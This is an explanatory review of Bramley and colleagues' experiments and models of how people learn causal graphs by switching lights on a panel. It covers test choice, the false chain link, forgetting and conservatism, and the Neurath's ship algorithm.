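In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley and colleagues propose that people avoid the heavy computation of exact information gain by focusing on one narrow question. In their model, learners keep a single current graph in mind and choose a question about it, preferring whatever recent evidence leaves most uncertain. They then pick the test that best answers that question, treating all possible answers as equally likely and ignoring anything else the test might reveal.

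A learner may ask whether light A causes light C, C causes A, or the two have no link, while taking the rest of their current graph for granted. They may also ask what one light can affect, directly or indirectly, or whether their current graph is right at all. Bramley and colleagues model this last question as Steyvers and colleagues do, by comparing the current graph with one that has no links.

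To find out what A does, the learner switches A on and leaves the other lights free, but to check the current graph, the learner switches on the lights at the top of the graph.

How a learner tests a single pair of variables depends on the graph it has drawn so far. Suppose it has drawn A→B and B→C and is testing for a direct link from A to C. If it switches on A and leaves B free, B will probably turn on C even if there is no direct link, so the learner gains only 0.11 bits about the link. Holding B off raises the gain to 0.42 bits. But a learner that hasn't yet drawn an arrow from B to C expects B to make no difference to C, so it has no reason to hold B off.

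On this account, whether people add a false direct link to a chain depends on the order in which they ask their questions. Someone who works out A→B and B→C first will see that B could be carrying the effect of A on C, and will control for B. Someone who asks about A and C first will switch on A, see C light and draw an arrow from A to C. That arrow will then look well supported, and it will stay unless the person goes back to it later.

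### How far the choices fit

The experiments in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* were harder than the original task. In the first, 120 online participants worked on graphs of three and four lights, with only six or eight tests each. The links and background rates varied between groups. The second was the study of 111 undergraduates who had not learned the rates in advance.

An ideal learner changes its tests as it learns. In the first experiment, it always began with simple interventions, but these made up less than half of its choices by the last test. It also held more lights off when the links were strong. People's choices changed little with experience or link strength. Simple interventions fell from 57% of their first tests to 50% of their last, and the groups with different rates chose much the same tests. This is what one would expect if people pick a local question and answer it without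 weighing everything they have seen.

People also switched on a light more often if their current graph gave it an effect (49% of the time, compared with 30% for other lights). This suggests that they were sometimes checking their current graph, although someone who only wanted to know what the most promising light does would behave similarly.

Controlled tests made up 38% of the undergraduates' choices, compared with 12% on the three-light problems in the first experiment. Simple interventions made up another 39%. Bramley and colleagues suggest that not knowing the rates may have made people focus more narrowly, or that students with scientific training may test things differently from a mixed group of online workers. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because they differed both in who took part and in whether participants knew the rates. According to Bramley Lab's *Errata*,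 the article's two published graphs of the types of test chosen in these experiments were mistakenly drawn from an earlier study. The correction doesn't mention the percentages in the text.

On a final problem, whose hidden graph was a chain, the undergraduates also wrote down why they chose each of six tests before seeing its result. Two coders sorted the explanations into eight categories and agreed on 73% of them. On the first test, the most common reason was to see what a particular light affects. After that, it was usually to learn about one specific link. Later explanations were more varied, and more of them were about checking the current graph or finding out how noisy the lights were.

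On average, participants gave explanations for their tests from three different categories, and only five of the 111 gave the same kind all six times. Some tests reveal nothing about the wires, but people ran them to find out how often lights come on by themselves or how often links fail. A benchmark that counts only information about the wires gives such a test no credit, but it can be useful to someone who doesn't know those rates.

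People's explanations are imperfect evidence, because they may mention only the most obvious of several reasons or make up a reason afterwards, but here they can be compared with the tests people chose. When people said they were asking about one link, or about the effects of one light, they had usually chosen the best test for that question. When they said they were checking their current graph, the test usually looked more like a question about the effects of the light at the top of the chain. In a chain, both aims require the same test, so the mismatch may not mean much.

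Bramley and colleagues then fitted the models to the tests of 370 people, including the 139 from the original experiment:

| Model of what the person was asking | People fitted best |
|---|---|
| What one light affects | 121 |
| A mixture of local questions | 77 |
| Whether the current graph is right | 43 |
| One link | 36 |
| Everything at once (exact information gain) | 58 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 35 |

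Of the 370 people, 277 looked more like they were asking local questions. Information gain had earlier fitted 117 of 139 people best, but it was compared only with probability and payment, all computed over the whole set of graphs. Once local questions were among the options, the exact model fitted only four of the same 139 people best, and the question of what one light affects fitted 82. The earlier result still shows that these people were seeking information more than payment, but it's weak evidence that they were computing information gain over all 25 graphs.

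However, the original task does not separate these accounts well. Switching on one light at a time is the best way to answer "What does this light do?", and it is also the test an ideal learner runs first. People differed from the ideal learner mostly in later tests, when they kept switching on single lights after an ideal learner would have changed to controlled tests. A person who learned slowly could do the same for a different reason.

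Local questions were a less successful model of the undergraduates' choices. The mixture of local questions still fitted those choices slightly better overall than exact information gain did, but exact information gain was the best model for 39 of the 111 undergraduates, more than any other single model. These 39 identified 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the 24 people whose tests fitted questions about one link. Bramley and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that they do not yet have a good model of what the 39 were doing.

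## Accuracy over a series of interventions

In the first experiment of *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, 79 online workers had 12 tests to work out each of five graphs. On average, they got 9.0 of the 15 pairs of lights right, and they got 34% of the whole graphs right. Both figures are well above chance, but the simulated learners that Bramley and colleagues ran on the same task got more than 14 pairs right.

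### Two clusters of scores

Few of the 79 people scored close to the average. Scores clustered near 5, the level expected from guessing, and near the top of the scale. The average would be the same if half the people had guessed and the other half had scored 13. People did not do noticeably better on later graphs than on earlier ones, or on a graph they had already seen in the practice round.

The low scorers might have misunderstood the task or forgotten the results of their earlier tests. Steyvers and colleagues had already suggested that memory limits this kind of learning. Bramley and colleagues checked both explanations with 60 new online workers. Half had a button that brought up a reminder of the instructions. The other half had the button and a picture of every test they had run on the current graph, with its result.

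| Help on the screen | People | Pairs right out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 9.0 |
| Reminder of the instructions | 30 | 11.1 |
| Reminder and a record of past tests | 30 | 12.1 |

With the reminder, far fewer people scored near chance. Many of the low scorers in the first experiment were probably confused about what to do, although the comparison is not strict because the two experiments recruited different people at different times.

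People with the record of past tests finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for people without it. They also scored another point higher, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance between groups of 30, and scores in both groups were so high that the record could not have helped much. The result is therefore weak evidence that memory doesn't matter in this task, and better evidence that memory wasn't the main reason for the cluster of low scores.

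### Where the points went

Bramley and colleagues also computed what several ideal learners would score on the same five graphs. Putting their figures in order with the human scores gives a ladder:

| Learner | Pairs right out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best tests and reads them perfectly | 14.1 to 14.6 |
| Reads people's own tests perfectly | 13.4 |
| *People with a reminder and a record* | 12.1 |
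| Reads randomly chosen tests perfectly | 11.6 |
| *People with a reminder* | 11.1 |
| Only watches, and reads what it sees perfectly | 9.35 |
| *People with no help* | 9.0 |
| Guesses | 5 |

Some of these figures must be totals over all five problems, although the paper describes them as points per problem, because each problem was worth only three points.

People who had no help scored slightly below an ideal learner that only watches the panel. That learner gets very little information, because the panel usually stays dark. The tests people ran gave them far more information. An ideal learner given the same results would have scored 13.1 and got 70% of the whole graphs right, about twice the 34% they managed.

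People's tests were also much better than random ones. Random tests would have supported a score of 11.6 points, and the best tests up to 14.6. People's tests supported 13.4, which is 60% of the way from random to best.

Comparing these scores also separates the points people lost by choosing worse tests from those they lost by misinterpreting the results. Measured against the information-maximising learner's score of 14.6, the 79 people lost 1.5 points through their choice of tests and 4.1 through misinterpretation. The 60 people in the second experiment averaged 11.6, and an ideal learner would have scored 13.5 from the same tests. They lost 1.1 points through their choice of tests and 1.9 through misinterpretation.

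*Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (Bramley, Dayan and Lagnado, 2015) gives figures for a similar division on a harder task. In the study, 150 online workers learned ten graphs, half with three lights and half with four, with six or eight tests on each. For some people, links never failed and lights never came on by themselves, while for others, links worked 60% of the time and lights came on by themselves 40% of the time. An ideal learner that chose its own tests got 81% of the pairs right on average, an ideal learner given the people's tests would have got 69%, and the people got about 54%.

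| Experiment | Tests per graph | Lost by choosing (percentage points) | Lost by reading (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 people, no help | 12 | 10 | 27 |
| 60 people, with a reminder | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| 150 people, nine noise levels | 6 or 8 | 12 | about 15 |

In all three experiments, people lost more points by misinterpreting test results than by choosing poor tests. The gap varied a good deal and was largest in the experiment where many participants seem not to have understood the task. Under this method, points lost because someone is unsure what the arrows mean count as misinterpretation, even if that person chose sensible tests. Once a reminder was available, the loss from misinterpretation fell by about half.

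The number of tests probably matters as well. With 12 tests on three lights, a learner can waste several and still have enough evidence to identify most graphs, so poor choices lower accuracy only slightly. With six or eight tests and more noise, each wasted test lowers accuracy more, and the two losses become closer in size.

The choice of tests may still have been important, even though it caused only a small loss on average. The informativeness of people's tests accounted for 31% to 39% of the variation in their scores, depending on how Bramley and colleagues measured it. People who fixed all three lights averaged only 8 points. The people who chose good tests seem largely to have been those who could use the results.

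### Fewer tests and noisier lights

Because some people came close to a perfect score with 12 tests, Bramley and colleagues made the task harder in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*. In the first new experiment, 120 online workers studied ten graphs, with six tests on each three-light graph and eight on each four-light graph. The links worked 90% or 75% of the time, and lights came on by themselves 10% or 25% of the time. Each of the four combinations had 30 people, who learned their rates from the instructions. After every test, people redrew the whole graph without seeing their previous answer. Their bonus depended on their graph after a randomly chosen test.

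The second experiment used the same four combinations with 111 undergraduates, who did not learn the rates. They had six tests on each of six three-light graphs, including one with no links, followed by a seventh problem whose hidden graph was another chain.

People did better than guessing in every condition of both experiments. The table gives the percentage of pairs they got right for each type of graph, with the earlier experiments in the first row:

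| Experiment | Single link | Common cause | Chain | Common effect | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 people, 12 tests | 69% | 63% | 66% | 71% | 67% |
| 120 people, three lights, 6 tests | 57% | 56% | 51% | 60% | 55% |
| 120 people, four lights, 8 tests | 56% | 58% | 48% | 57% | 49% |
| 111 students, unknown rates, 6 tests | 62% | 65% | 61% | 60% | 61% |

In all four conditions, the online workers were less accurate than an ideal Bayesian learner given the same data, as were most groups of students. In two student groups, the shortfall was too small to be reliable under at least one of the assumptions Bramley and colleagues tried about the rates. These groups had about 14 people each, and the causal links they studied worked only 75% of the time, so a modest shortfall would have been hard to detect.

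Individual scores again varied widely around these averages. Of the 120 online workers, 79 scored high enough to rule out guessing, as did 71 of the 111 students. The rest, about a third in each experiment, could have been guessing throughout.

In explaining their tests on the last problem, some students wrote that they had clicked at random or didn't understand. These students averaged about 10 of the 21 pairs correct over all seven problems. Those who wrote about one particular link averaged 14.5, and those who wrote about the effects of one light, the current graph or the noise in the system averaged 13.9.

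Adding a fourth light hardly changed accuracy, although people who compared whole graphs would have had about 20 times as many to consider. People who judged one pair of lights at a time would have had only twice as many to judge, six instead of three. Participants also had two extra tests on the larger graphs, which may have made up for some of the added difficulty.

The students were not good at estimating the rates themselves. According to *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat*, which first reported this experiment, they estimated on average that the links worked 75% of the time when the true rate was 90%, and 64% when it was 75%. They also greatly overestimated how often lights came on by themselves, averaging 37% when the true rate was 10% and 48% when it was 25%. These background estimates are less trustworthy, because a storage error, noted in the later paper, affected 58 of the 111.

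Participants' confidence rose as they ran more tests, from 0.57 after the first to 0.78 after the last, on a scale from 0 ("guess") to 1 ("sure"). But their confidence in a link correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the probability an ideal learner would give it from the same data.

### Why background noise does more harm

In both new experiments, people were less accurate when lights came on by themselves more often, but weaker links made no reliable difference. The 150 people in *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* had shown the same pattern.

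Background noise and unreliable links can hurt an ideal learner about equally. Suppose the learner is testing one possible link, with the other lights held off, and gives even odds that the link exists. If links work 90% of the time and lights come on by themselves 10% of the time, the learner gains 0.55 bits of information from one test. Lowering the link strength to 75% reduces the gain to 0.37 bits, and raising the background rate to 25% instead reduces it to 0.38.

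People's answers suggest why they were more sensitive to one than to the other. The 150 people drew more links as background noise increased, from an average of 2.8 per graph with no noise to 3.1 when lights came on by themselves 40% of the time, although the true average was 2.6 throughout. This would happen if people tended to assume that the light they had just switched on had caused any others to light up. That tendency would also explain the most common mistake in these experiments.

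### The extra link in a chain

When the true graph was the chain A→B→C, many people added a direct link from A to C, making the graph fully connected. In the first experiment of *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, 18 of the 79 people made this mistake, while 20 got the chain right. The next most common mistake was drawing the common cause B←A→C, which seven people did.

| Experiment | Drew the chain correctly | Added the direct link A→C |
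|---|---|---|
| 79 people, no help | 20 | 18 |
| 30 people with a reminder | 12 | 12 |
| 30 people with a reminder and a record | 18 | 8 |

The reminder cleared up a lot of confusion about the task but didn't eliminate this error. The record of past tests may have helped, but the groups are too small to be sure.

In the first experiment, people marked "no link" for 30% of pairs, close to the true 33%, so they did not simply favor drawing arrows. The extra link in a chain makes only one pair wrong, so chains look much harder when accuracy is scored by whole graphs than by pairs.

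Perhaps these participants thought that an arrow could stand for an indirect effect, which would make A→C a correct description of a chain. Bramley and colleagues rejected this explanation because the instructions had demonstrated that holding the middle light off stops activity from passing along a chain, though some participants may not have understood the demonstration.

Part of the difficulty comes from the tests. Suppose someone switches each light on four times and never runs a controlled test. Almost all the evidence about the link from A to C comes from the four tests of A. In 20% of cases, B and C both light up in all four, and even an ideal learner would slightly favour the fully connected graph. Overall, an ideal learner choosing only between the chain and the fully connected graph would correctly pick the chain about 74% of the time.

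Across the three groups in the table, 88 people drew one of the two graphs, and 50 of them (57%) drew the chain. If their tests were roughly like this, much of the error would have remained even if they had read the results perfectly. In general, though, people lost more by misreading results than by choosing poor tests. The pattern here also fits the benefit of controlled tests mentioned earlier, where each informative controlled test was associated with 0.18 more points on a problem.

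### Judging each link separately

In *Causal learning with local computations* (2009), Fernbach and Sloman proposed that people keep a single graph in mind instead of comparing whole graphs, and update its links one by one using whatever stands out on each trial. The key idea, which Wellen and Danks give in *Learning Causal Structure through Local Prediction-error Learning* (2012), is that when someone intervenes on a variable and others change, the learner concludes that the variable caused each of those changes.

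Judging each pair of variables separately takes very little memory and can produce an answer from a few trials. It also avoids comparing all the possible graphs, whose number grows rapidly with the number of variables. Five variables form only ten pairs, each with three options.

The drawback of judging each link separately is that the links can combine into the wrong graph. In a chain where A causes B and B causes C, C comes on more often when A is switched on, so a learner who looks only at A and C has good reason to suspect a link between them. The same is true of A and B, and of B and C. Each judgement is sensible by itself, but together they add a false link from A to C, because the learner hasn't checked whether B already accounts for A's effect on C.

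*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* reports that Fernbach and Sloman ran three experiments in which people saw the results of interventions that the researchers had selected. The participants drew systematic conclusions from small amounts of data. They were particularly bad at chains and often added a link from the first variable to the last. Unlike an ideal learner's, their answers also depended on the order of the trials. A model in which people judge each link separately fitted the answers better than a Bayesian model did.

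That last result held for people with no prior training. Pretraining reduced the errors, so judging links separately looks more like a default that people can partly overcome than a limit on what they can understand.

Wellen and Danks turned the idea into a model that also learns from observation. For each possible link, the model keeps several rough estimates of the link's strength and corrects them after each trial by comparing the outcome with its prediction. It adds the link when the estimates are reliably above zero and removes it when they aren't. They tested the model on data from Lagnado and Sloman's computer-network study.

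The comparison with a Bayesian model gave mixed results. The model that learned links separately accounted for 47% of the variance in how many people endorsed each link, and the Bayesian model for 23%. But the Bayesian predictions correlated more strongly with people's answers (0.97 compared with 0.74). Correlation ignores the overall size of the predictions, so people may have broadly agreed with the ideal learner about which links were more likely while being much less decisive. This kind of evidence cannot settle whether people judge links separately or compare graphs in some noisy way.

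### The simple endorser

Bramley and colleagues' version of this idea for the panel is the rule of thumb described earlier, which they call the simple endorser. In full, it has four steps:

1. Switch one light on and leave the others free.
2. Draw an arrow from that light to every other light that comes on, replacing any arrow that ran the other way.
3. Erase any arrow from that light to a light that stays dark.
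4. Go on to another light, keeping the drawing but not the result.

Suppose the hidden graph is the chain A→B→C, with the usual strength of 80% and background rate of 10%. The learner starts with a blank drawing and tests A, B and C in turn. These are the most probable results:

| Test | Most probable result | Change to the drawing | Drawing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | B and C both light (67%) | Add A→B and A→C | Common cause B←A→C |
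| B on | C lights, A stays dark (74%) | Add B→C | Fully connected |
| C on | A and B stay dark (81%) | None | Fully connected |

The rule adds a false arrow from A to C on the first test and never removes it. Switching on B shows that B affects C, but the rule has no step for checking whether this makes that arrow unnecessary.

This exact sequence occurs about 40% of the time, and the learner ends with the correct chain only about 9% of the time. The correct answer requires B to light and C to stay dark on the first test, which happens when the link from B to C fails. If links never failed and no light came on by itself, the rule would produce the fully connected graph for every chain.

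When the hidden graph is fully connected, the rule draws it about 47% of the time. It draws the same graph almost as often when the hidden graph is a chain, so we can infer very little from a fully connected answer about which of the two is true. Because each new result replaces the earlier ones, the learner is no more likely to be right after two or four rounds of A, B and C than after one.

People did better than the simple endorser rule predicts. In the first experiment, 20 people drew the chain correctly and 18 added the link, whereas someone following the rule would add the link about four times as often as they drew the chain correctly. Most people must therefore have done more than strictly follow the rule, even if it describes the direction of their errors.

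The rule also reproduces the effect of background noise. Suppose a learner applies it to the five standard graphs, testing each light once in random order. When links work 90% of the time and the background rate is 10%, the learner gets an average of 11.8 of the 15 pairs right. Weakening the links to 75% lowers this average to 10.9. Raising the background rate to 25% instead lowers it to 10.0, which is twice the drop.

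Weak links have one compensating benefit for this learner. In a chain, they make it less likely that switching on A will light C, so the learner draws the false arrow from A to C less often (62% of tests, down from 84%). Extra background activity has no such benefit, because it turns on unconnected lights and the learner draws an arrow to each of them.

### What a controlled test changes

Suppose the learner has drawn the fully connected graph and now runs one more test, switching A on and holding B off. If the true graph is the chain A→B→C, C stays off 90% of the time, and the learner erases the arrow from A to C, leaving the correct graph.

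Adding this single test at the end of the round raises the learner's chance of drawing the chain correctly from about 9% to about 45%. When the direct link is real, however, it fails and C stays dark in 18% of such tests. The learner then erases a true arrow, and its chance of getting a fully connected graph right falls from about 47% to about 40%. An ideal learner would keep the arrow after one dark C if earlier tests had given strong evidence for it.

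Bramley and colleagues call the learner that sometimes adds such a test the disambiguator. Their model adds these tests at random. They suggest that a more realistic learner would run one right after a confusing result, when switching on one light has lit both of the others and the chain, the common cause and the fully connected graph all remain plausible. This learner would keep the same light switched on for the extra test.

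The students in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* ran controlled tests far more often than the online workers had, and fewer of them made the error. Of the 111 students, 17 added the direct link on their first chain and 11 did on the second, which came at the end. Overall accuracy was no better on the second chain, so the students who avoided this mistake must have made others.

Only one student added the link both times, though about two would be expected to do so if the errors had fallen on people at random. The mistake was therefore not a fixed habit of the students who made it on the first chain. Seeing the correct graph after their first attempt may have taught them to look out for the false link. Or the error may depend mostly on how a particular problem unfolds, such as which light a person tests first and whether C happens to stay dark.

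People also add the extra link in systems other than panels of lights. In *Less is more*, where the variables changed continuously, they often mistook an indirect effect for a direct one. This error was less common among people whose expectations about the system were accurate because its variables had real-world names. Someone who already knows roughly how a system works has a reason to doubt a direct link that the simple endorser would draw immediately.

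## Forgetting, conservatism and revising one graph at a time

Most of the scores so far come from people's final answers, but in the panel experiments people also updated their drawings as they went along, which shows how their beliefs changed. In *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat*, Bramley and colleagues compared the drawings of 150 people with the answers an ideal learner would have given after seeing the same results. On average, people added, removed or reversed 0.94 links per test, while the ideal learner changed 1.78.

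When people did change their drawing, they tended to make it fit the tests they had just run and to neglect the earlier ones. Steyvers and colleagues' 2003 study of mind-reading aliens gave an early sign of this. According to Bramley and colleagues, many participants chose graphs as if they remembered only the result of their final intervention, while others seemed to remember a little more.

The same people relied on the latest test and were slow to change their drawings. These habits seem to conflict, since someone who relies on the latest test should change their drawing often when noisy lights keep producing inconsistent results.

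One possible explanation for the small number of changes is that leaving a drawing alone takes no clicks. Bramley and colleagues checked this with the 111 undergraduates in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*. For some students the previous drawing stayed on the screen, and for others it disappeared at the next test, so they had to draw every link again. The first group changed 0.73 links per test and the second 1.02. A learner that samples each answer afresh from the ideal posterior would have changed 1.86. Avoiding clicks may therefore explain some of the inertia, but not most of it. The gap between the two groups may even overstate this effect, because students whose drawing disappeared could have forgotten what they had drawn and changed a link by accident.

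### Adding two biases to the ideal learner

In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley and colleagues start from the ideal learner and add one adjustable number for each habit. The first is a forgetting rate, f, between 0 and 1. Before each update, the learner's current beliefs are blended with a uniform distribution over the m candidate graphs:

blended prior for g = (1 − f) × P(g) + f / m

When f is 0 the learner remembers everything, and when f is 1 it starts from scratch on every test. After blending, the learner applies Bayes' theorem to the new result. Because blending happens before every test, older results lose weight with each test, while the newest counts in full.

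The second number is a conservatism factor, c. Before the learner draws its answer and chooses its next test, it multiplies by c the probability of every graph that agrees with the links it has already drawn, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If it has drawn only A→B and left the other pairs blank, all graphs that contain A→B get the boost. If it has marked all three pairs, only one graph does. After each test, the learner carries forward only the unboosted probabilities, so the preference for the drawn graph does not build up by itself.

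The typical fitted values were a forgetting rate of 0.81 and a conservatism factor of about 10. To see their effect, suppose a learner considering the three graphs from the earlier worked example gives the chain A→B→C a probability of 70%, the common cause B←A→C 14% and the fully connected graph 16%, and has drawn the chain. The learner then switches A on and holds B off, and C lights. This outcome has a probability of 10% under the chain and 82% under each of the other two graphs.

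| Stage | Chain | Common cause | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 70.0% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| After forgetting | 40.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
| After the new result | 7.6% | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After the boost for the drawn graph | 45.2% | 27.2% | 27.6% |
| *Ideal learner after the same result* | 22.2% | 36.3% | 41.5% |

This learner's underlying beliefs have overreacted to the new evidence. It gives the chain 7.6%, while the ideal learner still gives it 22.2%, because forgetting wiped out most of the earlier evidence for the chain. Its choice of graph has underreacted, since it still finds the chain most probable when the ideal learner would now draw the fully connected graph. The model also allows for some randomness in what people draw, and at the typical fitted value the learner would keep the chain about five times in six.

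If C lit again when the test was repeated, the boosted probabilities of the three graphs would each be about a third, so the learner would probably abandon the chain. The ideal learner would by then give the chain a probability of only 3%.

### How well the model fits

Bramley and colleagues fitted 21 models to the tests and drawings of each of their 139 participants. The table compares the four models in which people choose tests to maximise information. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. Pseudo-R² is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and rises towards 1 as the predictions improve.

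| Model | BIC | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bias | 75,236 | 0.25 |
| Conservatism only | 68,190 | 0.33 |
| Forgetting only | 64,039 | 0.37 |
| Both | 54,757 | 0.47 |

Of the 21 models, the one with both biases best fitted 103 of the 139 people. Those 103 averaged 11.3 points out of 15, compared with 6.6 for the other 36. Of the 36, 24 were in the first experiment, and the model that best fitted many of them chooses at random but tends to keep its earlier drawing.

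Forgetting alone does not fit much better than a rule of thumb. The forgetful learner has a BIC of 64,039, compared with 64,985 for the simple endorser, which computes no probabilities and draws arrows from whatever light the learner switched on to whatever lights up. Combining forgetting with conservatism gives a clear improvement.

The model separates forgetting and conservatism less cleanly than its formulas suggest. Across all participants, the median fitted forgetting rate was 0.47 when the model left out conservatism and 0.81 when it included it. Without conservatism, the model can explain why someone keeps the same drawing only by assuming that they remember the evidence for it. With conservatism, it can attribute this to a tendency to stick with the earlier drawing, so the estimated forgetting rate rises. The fitted rate is therefore not a direct measure of how much people forgot.

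### Forgetting with the evidence in view

The three groups in this study had different amounts of help, and their forgetting rates differed accordingly. These are medians from the version without conservatism. The last column applies each rate to the three-graph example and gives the highest probability the chain could ever reach if C stayed dark in an unlimited run of controlled tests:

| Help on the screen | Forgetting rate | Ceiling on the chain |
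|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 82% |
| Reminder of the instructions | 0.30 | 94% |
| Reminder and a record of past tests | 0.25 | 95% |

An ideal learner is more than 98% certain after three such tests and keeps becoming more certain, while a forgetful learner stops gaining certainty once forgetting removes as much as each new result adds.

The reminder reduced estimated forgetting the most, even though it contained no information about people's earlier tests. Much of the first group's forgetting estimate of 0.71 therefore probably reflects confusion about the task, because the model counts inconsistent answers as forgetting.

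The 0.25 is more surprising, because the third group could see all their past results. A model without forgetting was the better fit for only one of its 30 people, who got every pair right. Bramley and colleagues conclude that the forgetting rate captures a tendency to attend more to new evidence than to old, even when the old evidence is still available. This is plausible, because combining a new result with a dozen old ones takes effort, and the person has just been waiting for the new one. But the rate could also reflect other errors. A person who uses every result but misjudges how strongly each one counts will end up less certain than the ideal learner, and the model has few ways other than forgetting to represent that.

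Results from a different task are mixed. In Bramley, Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *The order of things*, 86 people watched clips in which three parts, A, B and E, activated in various orders, and divided 100 points among seven possible graphs. They answered once after three clips and again after a fourth. One group had no record of earlier clips, one had a summary of the order of events, and one had a summary with the exact delays. The three groups answered almost identically, so here too forgetting was not the main limit on performance.

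However, these people underreacted to the latest evidence. With one device, the first three clips favoured a graph in which A and B had to activate before E, and people gave it 53 points on average. In the fourth clip E activated before B, which ruled out that graph and left only A→E possible. People still gave the impossible graph 20 points and A→E only 37. The data closely fitted a rule in which people move halfway from their old beliefs to the ideal learner's new ones.

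Bramley and colleagues call this conservatism too, but here people discounted the new evidence, perhaps because they suspected that parts could sometimes activate on their own, whereas on the panel they counted it in full and gave extra weight to whatever they had already drawn. The preference for recent evidence may therefore depend on the task, for instance on whether the evidence comes from a test people have just chosen themselves.

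### Why conservatism can make up for forgetting

A person's drawing of a causal graph summarises the evidence they have seen so far. Suppose someone draws a link from A to B after three tests. By the sixth test they may not remember why, but they can reasonably assume they had a good reason. Bramley and colleagues argue that favouring graphs that agree with the drawing can therefore recover some of what the person has forgotten.

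A learner who has forgotten every result has only their own drawing to go on, so how strongly they should prefer it depends on how often their drawings are right. If they are right 34% of the time, as people's final graphs were in the first experiment, the remaining 66% is spread over 24 other graphs, or 2.75% each on average. The drawn graph is then about 12 times as probable as an average alternative, close to the fitted factor of 10. The preference should be weaker for drawings made early in a problem, which are less likely to be right. If those are right a quarter of the time, the factor should be 8.

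The factor should be smaller for a learner who still remembers some of the results behind the drawing, since they would otherwise count those results twice, once directly and once through the drawing. So more forgetful people should be more conservative, and in the fitted models they were, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across participants between the fitted values for forgetting and conservatism. But the fitting could produce such a correlation by itself, because a change in one value can partly offset a change in the other. People with higher values of either also scored lower, so conservatism at best partly made up for forgetting.

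### From probabilities to a single graph

The conservative, forgetful learner is still an implausible description of how people think, because it holds a probability for each of the 25 possible graphs of three lights and updates all of them after each test. With four lights it would need 543 probabilities, yet people were about as accurate on those problems as on three-light ones.

*Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* proposed a simpler model, in which the learner holds one graph and no probabilities. After each test, the learner looks for a graph that explains the latest result without changing too many links. Suppose it has drawn B→C, switches A on, and sees B and C light. Adding A→B explains the result with one change. Redrawing the graph as a common cause, B←A→C, also explains it but takes three changes, so the learner prefers to add A→B.

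Models that balance these two considerations gave the best fit for 111 of the 150 participants. A model that favours small changes but does not use the evidence best fitted another 35, whose accuracy was no better than guessing. The ideal posterior was not the best fit for anyone, even with random noise added to its answers. Counting the changed links also worked much better than recording only whether the graph had changed, so people were revising parts of their drawings rather than simply choosing between keeping and replacing them.

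This model leaves out how the learner finds the graph with the best balance. Checking all 25 possible graphs for three variables, or all 543 for four, would bring back the original problem.

### Neurath's ship, step by step

Bramley and colleagues supplied a search procedure two years later in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*. They took the name from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace one beam at a time, but they have to stand on the rest of the ship while they do it. The learner starts with no links and repeats these steps after every test:

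1. Add the new result to a small store of recent results.
2. Pick one pair of lights at random. Treat the rest of the drawing as correct, and work out how probable the stored results make each option for that pair: no link, a link one way, or a link the other way. Options that would create a loop are out.
3. Choose one of the options, favouring the more probable ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then stop.
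5. If the drawing has changed, empty the store. Otherwise keep it for the next test.

Two numbers control the search. The number of repetitions varies from test to test, and the first number is its average. With an average of 1.5, the learner reconsiders no pairs after 22% of tests, one pair after 33% and two pairs after 25%. The second number, w, sets how strongly the learner favours more probable options. The learner raises each option's probability to the power w before choosing. With w at 1, it picks an option that has an 80% probability 80% of the time. With a large w, it nearly always picks the most probable option, and with w at 0 it picks at random.

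Both habits follow from this procedure. The learner changes its drawing too little because it stops after reconsidering only one or two pairs. It follows recent evidence too closely because it no longer has the older results, only the links it drew from them.

The procedure is a shortened form of Gibbs sampling, a standard method in statistics for problems with too many hypotheses to list. A learner with w at 1 that kept every result and reconsidered pairs for long enough would end with a random sample from the ideal posterior, whatever graph it started from. Stopping early saves effort but leaves the answer partly dependent on the starting graph.

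### A short run of the algorithm

Suppose the hidden graph is the chain A→B→C, with the usual 80% strength and 10% background rate, and w is 1. One possible run goes like this:

| Test | Result | Pair reconsidered | Choice | Its probability | Drawing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on | B and C light | A and C | A→C | 80% | A→C |
| | | A and B | A→B | 80% | B←A→C |
| B on | C lights, A dark | B and C | B→C | 80% | Fully connected |
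| A on, B held off | C dark | A and C | No link | 83% | A→B→C |

After the first test, the learner considers A and C while its drawing has no other links. C is 8.2 times as likely to light with a link from A to C as without one, so the learner draws the link. It then draws a common cause, as the simple endorser would. After the second test, it adds B→C, which makes the graph fully connected. In the third test, B is off and the drawing already includes B→C, so only the direct link from A could reliably light C. C stays dark, so the learner removes the A→C link.

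The result depends on the order in which the learner picks pairs. After the first test, it could have considered A and B, then B and C. With A→B already drawn, B→C has a probability of 79%, and choosing it completes the correct chain. A simple endorser could never reach the chain after one test, because it draws arrows only from the light it has switched on.

The learner can still go wrong from there. If it has one more repetition and picks A and C, the direct link has a probability of 54%, because a second cause makes it slightly more probable that C lights up. With w at 6, the typical value for the first group of participants, the learner adds the link 73% of the time. So a learner that strongly favours the more probable option will often turn a correct chain into a fully connected graph because of one result that provides almost no evidence.

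Step 5 also matters when a result is misleading. Suppose C had lit by chance in the third test. The learner would most likely have kept the direct link, and the misleading result would have stayed in the store because the drawing had not changed. If C then stayed dark in a repeat of the test, the two results would still favour the link, with a probability of 62%. The probability of removing it would rise to 75% only after C stayed dark a second time.

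### Two rival shortcuts

Bramley and colleagues compared Neurath's ship with the simple endorser and "win-stay, lose-sample", two other accounts in which people hold a single graph. Bonawitz, Denison, Gopnik and Griffiths proposed "win-stay, lose-sample" in 2014 after finding that the causal judgements of children and adults also depended on their previous answers.

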